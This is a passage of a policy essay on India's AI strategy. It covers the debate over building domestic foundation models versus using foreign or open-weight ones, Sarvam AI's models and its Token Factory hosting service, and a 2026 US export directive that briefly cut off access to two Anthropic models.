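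Some of their examples don't need an LLM. For example, they want AI that predicts how a patient's diabetes will progress, which is a job for a specialised medical model. The Takshashila Institution gives a similar example from farming, in which a model trained on local crop diseases identifies a pest and a small language model explains the result to the farmer in her own language. Varma would call both narrow models, and Nilekani would probably call them use cases.

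The remaining dispute is over the middle option, training a modest general model from scratch in India. Ashish and Bhattacharya think India should do this for its languages, while Nilekani seems to rule it out with his phrase "one more LLM". Singapore found a cheaper way to cover its region's languages. According to Palit and Kaur, the developers of its Sea-Lion model continued training existing models, and the result handles 13 languages, including Tamil and Javanese.

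Krishnan Narayanan, who studies the history of technology in India, wrote in Shaastra that India should build foundation models for national security, healthcare and governance, and rely on global models where less is at stake. A government can act on this advice, although "governance" could cover almost everything a ministry does.

### Aggarwal and Ghosh

Bhavish Aggarwal, who founded the ride-hailing company Ola and then Krutrim, wanted to take on the giants. Krutrim planned to make everything from chips to chatbots. In a July 2024 interview with ANI, *One day, we'll say ‘tumse nah ho payega’*, he said India had only about 2 percent of the global computing industry and should use AI to capture much more of it. He told another audience that "India can do to AI what China did to manufacturing". Nilekani expects profits to move towards applications, but Aggarwal thinks a country that only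 uses AI will keep sending most of the money abroad.

He was practical about where the models came from. After DeepSeek released R1, he proposed running its open model on Indian servers to speed up India's own work, according to Outlook Business' *India Can Use DeepSeek Model to Leapfrog AI Progress*. Krutrim has since run into serious trouble, and Outlook Business' *Ola's Krutrim in Crisis* blames the speed at which he pushed it. Its difficulties show how risky it is for a young company to attempt chips, data centres and models at once, but they don't settle whether India can build large models.

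Debjani Ghosh, a distinguished fellow at the government think tank NITI Aayog, says India must pursue both frontier research and diffusion. In Singh and Ghosh's *India's AI Ambitions and the Road to Viksit Bharat* (2026), a July podcast, she calls choosing between them "the wrong debate". If India only spreads AI, she argues, foreign companies will turn Indian data into "imported intelligence" and sell it back. She also asks what would happen to hospitals, schools and industry if the supply stopped after they came to depend on it.

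In April, Ghosh and V. Anantha Nageswaran wrote that the global race was shifting from building frontier models to spreading their use, according to The Goan's *India's AI pivot* (2026). Her July argument adds the condition that India should also control some of what it spreads, but she doesn't oppose diffusion itself.

Nilekani's answer to Ghosh's second worry is that another supplier will step in. But commodities can still be unsafe to import. Palit and Kaur compare models to energy and rare earths, which countries have used as weapons even though they trade on world markets. Ghosh's position is weaker on money. She would invest "across the stack" but doesn't say how to divide a budget that Alphabet could spend in five days. Good mid-sized models, which would cost far less than frontier research, might also meet her demand for "machinery" that turns Indian data into intelligence.

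### Why the government funds models as well

S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, told Choudhury and Tripathi in *For Any Indian Foundational AI Model to Succeed, It Must Compete Globally* that there was "considerable debate" early on about whether India should build its own model or rely on open-source ones and concentrate on applications. Because of this, the IndiaAI Mission deliberately launched its model programme later than the rest. Krishnan says a consensus then formed that India should use open-source models but also needs a foundational model of its own, because a home-built model would represent Indian languages and culture properly and make the country less dependent on any one foreign supplier.

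"Consensus" is a strong word, since Nilekani was still arguing in August 2026 that applications should come first. The government's interest in models also wasn't new. In March 2024, two months before Nilekani's "arms race" speech, the cabinet approved a plan that Palit and Kaur quote as promising "a specific emphasis" on indigenous large multimodal models. So the debate seems to have delayed the funding more than it changed the government's mind.

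The resulting policy borrows from both sides. Ashwini Vaishnaw, Union Minister of Electronics and Information Technology, ties sovereignty to the models, many of which developers launched at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Krishnan expects applications to create the most jobs, which is close to Nilekani's view.

Krishnan also insists that an Indian foundational model must compete worldwide on performance, usability and price. His reasons for funding one don't require it to meet such a high standard. A model that works well in Indian languages, or that ministries could fall back on in a crisis, might be worth paying for even if foreign models were cheaper.

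## Dependence on foreign models: Sarvam AI and the events of 2026

The wish for a fallback comes from the worry that a model's owner, or the owner's government, could cut off access, raise the price or change the answers. Varma and Nilekani both treat this worry lightly, but the founders of Sarvam AI, the Bengaluru start-up behind the 30- and 105-billion-parameter models, raise it more forcefully than almost anyone in India.

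### The "digital colony" argument

Vivek Raghavan, one of Sarvam's two founders, worked on Aadhaar for much of the past fifteen years, as Varma and Nilekani did, but he drew a different lesson from it. At the February summit where Varma also spoke, Raghavan said that much identity technology was proprietary before Aadhaar, and that India Stack became possible because Indians built an open version themselves (transcript in Digital Watch, *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*, 2026). He called leads in model size or chip speed "transitory". He argued that a country has to understand a core technology "from the foundational level" or it will become "a digital colony".

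He explained the phrase at the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November. When an Indian types a question into a foreign AI system, the data leaves the country. The company uses it to improve its model, which attracts more users. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). He compared this with colonial India, which exported cotton and imported cloth.

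The comparison works better for profits than for data. Cotton shipped to Lancashire could no longer be spun in India, but an Indian company can train on a recording of Marathi speech after Meta has used it. Indian developers can't get OpenAI's record of what people ask ChatGPT, and training an Indian model doesn't solve that problem unless many people use it. Sarvam has made a start, with more than a million minutes of voice conversation a day in 11 languages, according to Raghavan.

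Pratyush Kumar, the other founder, is less worried about monopoly. In February he told Padmanabhan (2026), in *Sarvam AI can train competitive models*, that nothing restricts building LLMs to a couple of companies, because "we are in a deflationary world of AI itself". He still thinks "India should be building its own thing", but he also wants to move from training models to using them "at a population scale", a goal close to Varma's. If Kumar is right that costs are falling, Indians have less reason to fear higher prices, since a supplier that raises them will lose customers to a cheaper one.

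Rishi Bal, executive vice president of BharatGen, is more concerned with the content of models' answers. In Outlook Business' *Indian AI Models Critical for Strategic, Cultural Reasons*, he says India should build both the "engine and steering wheel" of its AI. He says a global model asked about a stranger at the door might suggest calling 911, whereas an Indian's instinct might be to invite the stranger in and offer water. He also wants Indian models to reflect India's perspective on Kashmir, the region India disputes with Pakistan.

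These examples raise different problems. In Shaastra's example, someone asks an AI model how to cook hari ba subzi, a dish the Ho people of Jharkhand make from the flowers of the amaltas tree. The model treats the name as a spelling mistake and explains how to make a vegetable stir-fry. It lacks data, and a foreign developer could fix that by training on the same recipes an Indian one would use. Raghavan himself says models have become better in Indian languages. But a foreign company may never support a language as small as Ho, while BharatGen gathers scarce text and speech from publishers, local radio stations and scanned books.

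Somebody has to decide how a model should answer questions about Kashmir, because more data won't settle it, and Bal wants that to be someone in India. But a government that pays for a model can influence its answers, and some Indians may prefer a choice of foreign models to an Indian one that follows the official view.

Bal also argues that although small models are cheaper to run, the best way to make them is to build a large one first and distil it, because reasoning starts to appear at around 100 billion parameters. BharatGen therefore plans to move from 3 billion parameters to 7, 30 and 100 billion. This is a good reason to want a large model to distil from, but not a reason for that model to be Indian, and Nilekani's plan uses a foreign one for the same purpose.

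### What Sarvam has trained

Sarvam trained both of its language models from scratch. The smaller one was trained on 16 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It runs on a single GPU and is meant for live conversation. The larger one, with 105 billion parameters, is called Sarvam 105B and handles harder reasoning and web searches. Raghavan said a team of 15 young people built the models.

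The government supplied much of the computing power. Raghavan said Sarvam could not have trained the models without a grant of GPU time from the IndiaAI Mission. The Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) puts the financial and computing support at ₹246.72 crore (about ₹2.5 billion), or 2.4 percent of the mission's budget.

Sarvam's own benchmark results put the 105B model ahead of Google's Gemini Flash and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. Sarvam also says its 3-billion-parameter vision model reads documents better than much larger rivals. Raghavan added that the 105B model scored higher than DeepSeek's R1 had a year earlier, with less than a sixth of R1's 670 billion parameters. That is an impressive saving in size, but the comparison with a year-old model also supports Nilekani's remark that Sarvam had built what somebody else built the year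 before.

Sarvam also competes on price. Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that from late July the 105B model cost $0.80 per million tokens, compared with $4.50 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If the firm with the Marathi insurance assistant used a billion tokens a month, it would pay $800 instead of $4,500 or $9,000. It would save less if Sarvam's model needed more tokens or more attempts to answer the same question.

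Kumar announced the next model at Sarvam's developer conference that month. It will have more than a trillion parameters, roughly ten times as many as the 105B, and he said it would be competitive in coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research. He promised it within six months, that is, by the end of January 2027. The model, which would bring India closest to the frontier, is still in development. In mid-November the company planned to launch it "soon", and on 25 November S. Krishnan of the IT ministry said the government was continuing to support the work.

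### The June 2026 cutoff

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive covering two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 is the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, apparently prompted the directive, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

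The directive required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure it complied. The models returned on 1 July, 19 days later, according to Adam Conner's analysis for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the government ordered a ban on foreigners and Anthropic complied by shutting the models down for everyone. Accounts that describe a ban and those that describe a general shutdown are therefore both accurate. An AI company doesn't normally know its users' nationalities. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls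 to check. If companies adopt such controls, a future order could shut out foreigners without affecting Americans, and there would be less pressure in Washington to lift it.

Indian developers, think tanks and policy analysts responded by calling for independent AI infrastructure. The government sought assurances from the United States. On 25 June, while both models were still unavailable, Krishnan was in Washington for a summit on AI supply chains. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he said, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). He said US officials had explained how they would make sure access was not a problem for "trusted partners".

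It is hard to know how far that assurance can be relied on. President Trump's executive order of June set up a voluntary framework under which developers show the government their top models before release, and disclaims any licensing requirement. Conner argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, and notes that OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, officials reportedly finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner's open questions include which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An Indian bank therefore can't look up whether India counts as a trusted partner, or what might change that.

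The cutoff is a useful test of Varma's view that relying on a large general model is "no big deal". If the health insurer whose narrow model passes one claim in ten to such a model had relied on Fable 5, it would have needed a replacement for 19 days. It could have found one quickly, especially if it had already tested an alternative, which is Nilekani's point about switching. But switching between American suppliers, such as from Anthropic to OpenAI, protects a customer only against trouble at one company, not against a US government order that covers both.

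The test was also mild, because the directive named only two models, both so new that few Indian firms could have come to depend on them. Losing a model that hospitals or tax offices had used for three years would do far more damage.

### What a downloaded model protects against

An Indian firm can protect itself against such an order by keeping its own copy of an open-weight model. Kailash Nadh, chief technology officer of the Indian stockbroker Zerodha, made an early case for relying on these models in his essay *DeepSeek, AI sovereignty, and India* (2025), published about a week after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek had reportedly spent about $5 million on training, when other developers were spending hundreds of millions. Nadh argued that free models and the tools around them had become commodities, and asked whether creating a model was still "a sovereign priority".

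Nadh's reasoning resembles Nilekani's, but he would spend the money differently. He calls both GPUs and LLMs "transient artifacts" because today's chips suit today's models, and later models may work on other principles. He thinks a country is independent if it has people who can understand and produce the next breakthrough. He would therefore put the money into universities and research, which he expects to take ten or twenty years.

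The IndiaAI Mission had committed ₹12.75 billion in computing subsidies by early October, according to an analysis cited in Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where Is Its AI Industry?* Foundation-model builders accounted for ₹10.58 billion, or 83 percent. Researchers, students and fellows received 0.8 percent, and some got ₹18 each.

Open weights solve the problem that Indians faced in June. Khawam points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A firm that had downloaded a Chinese model in May could have run it throughout the cutoff, and no directive to the developer could have switched it off. The US framework also does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

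The firm still needs hardware to run its copy. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. The firm therefore needs at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, and in practice probably 16, because servers usually hold eight. At the mission's subsidised rate of about ₹65 per GPU per hour, 16 GPUs cost around ₹25,000 a day, no matter how little the model is used. The leading chips are American designs. The US government can't easily disable the ones already in India, but it can restrict the sale of new ones. An Indian model needs the same chips, so training one in India doesn't remove this dependence.

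A downloaded model also becomes outdated. Sashikumaar Ganesan, a professor at the Indian Institute of Science who founded the model builder ZenteiQ, told Shaastra that companies release open weights because it helps their business. Once they have gathered enough data and feedback, he said, "they may no longer want to share them". The best open-weight models are Chinese and already trail the leading closed models by some months, and new US chip rules may slow their makers further. Nadh was right to expect a new open model to beat R1 "soon enough", but his claim that open-source breakthroughs will continue whatever governments do seems less certain.

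How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. A model that reads insurance claims well today will probably still read them well in three years. But a bank defending itself against attackers who use the newest models can't wait three years for a newer one. Sarvam seems to have this in mind, since coding and cybersecurity are among the main purposes of its trillion-parameter model.

Open weights do less to address Bal's concern about content. A model reflects its developer's choices, so a Chinese model may present China's account of the disputed border with India. A firm can change some of these answers by fine-tuning if it knows which to look for.

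### Sarvam sells Chinese models

On 17 November, the day Business Standard reported Raghavan's warning about a digital colony, Sarvam announced that it had opened Token Factory, a service that lets customers choose a model, send requests through one API and pay by the token. Sarvam runs the models on GPUs in India. According to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026), Sarvam tries to keep costs down partly by storing repeated parts of prompts so the model doesn't have to process them again.

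Sarvam offered eight models, of which six were Chinese, one was Google's Gemma and one was its own, according to Bordoloi (2026), *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, and Business Standard's description of the catalogue. The Chinese models came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Sarvam was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day on one DeepSeek model alone.

Many Indians were angry online that a company with public support for building Indian models was selling access to Chinese ones. Bordoloi mostly defended Sarvam but wrote that public funds were, in a way, subsidising GPUs that mainly host Chinese models. The founders deny this. Raghavan said private money had paid for all the chips, in Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). Kumar said that Sarvam had used the subsidy to train its 105B model and that the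 money had gone to the GPU suppliers, according to Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026).

Krishnan backed the founders on 25 November, saying the ministry saw no misuse, "based on what Sarvam has told us" and on people's experience of the service (webindia123, *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row*, 2026). His statement is weaker evidence than an audit, but nobody has produced evidence against the founders' account. A weaker version of the complaint would still apply even if the chips are entirely separate, because Sarvam's investors have more money left for hosting when the state pays for training, though the same is true of almost any subsidy to a company with more than one product.

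Sarvam's main defence is that training models is expensive and hosting them brings in revenue. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per million tokens for the DeepSeek model, it would take in $45,000 a day, or about $16 million a year, before paying for chips and electricity. The government's support for Sarvam totals roughly $29 million, so income on that scale would matter, although the profit would be much smaller. Sarvam had already announced hosting in India at its July conference, alongside the trillion-parameter model, so the service was not a sudden change of plan.

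The founders also say that hosting in India keeps Indian data in the country. Kumar estimates that India uses a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them. Raghavan says Indians who use foreign services "double-pay", once with money and again with their data. Hosting in India keeps customers' questions away from DeepSeek, but the questions can still leak. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that underground markets sell prompts and responses taken from companies that host models, at around $1,000 per terabyte, and that some of it reveals the network addresses of core banking systems. They write that India has no mature security standard for such companies, so customers have to trust Sarvam's precautions.

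Some government departments also run open-weight models through similar services so that data "does not leak out of the country", Krishnan said. But ministers may ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). This resembles Krishnan Narayanan's advice to build models for the most sensitive work and use global ones elsewhere.

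Token Factory is the best evidence so far for the use-first side. India's best-known model builder sells other developers' models because customers want them, even though its own is available through the same API. But the service also leaves India relying on Chinese developers for new models and American companies for chips, and a customer who worries about either has only one Indian model to choose. Sarvam is betting that selling access to existing models can pay for building its own. The trillion-parameter model will test that bet, since customers will be able to compare it with DeepSeek and Kimi on price and quality. If they still choose the Chinese models, Sarvam may have a sound hosting business, but the government will have to decide how much to pay for a fallback.
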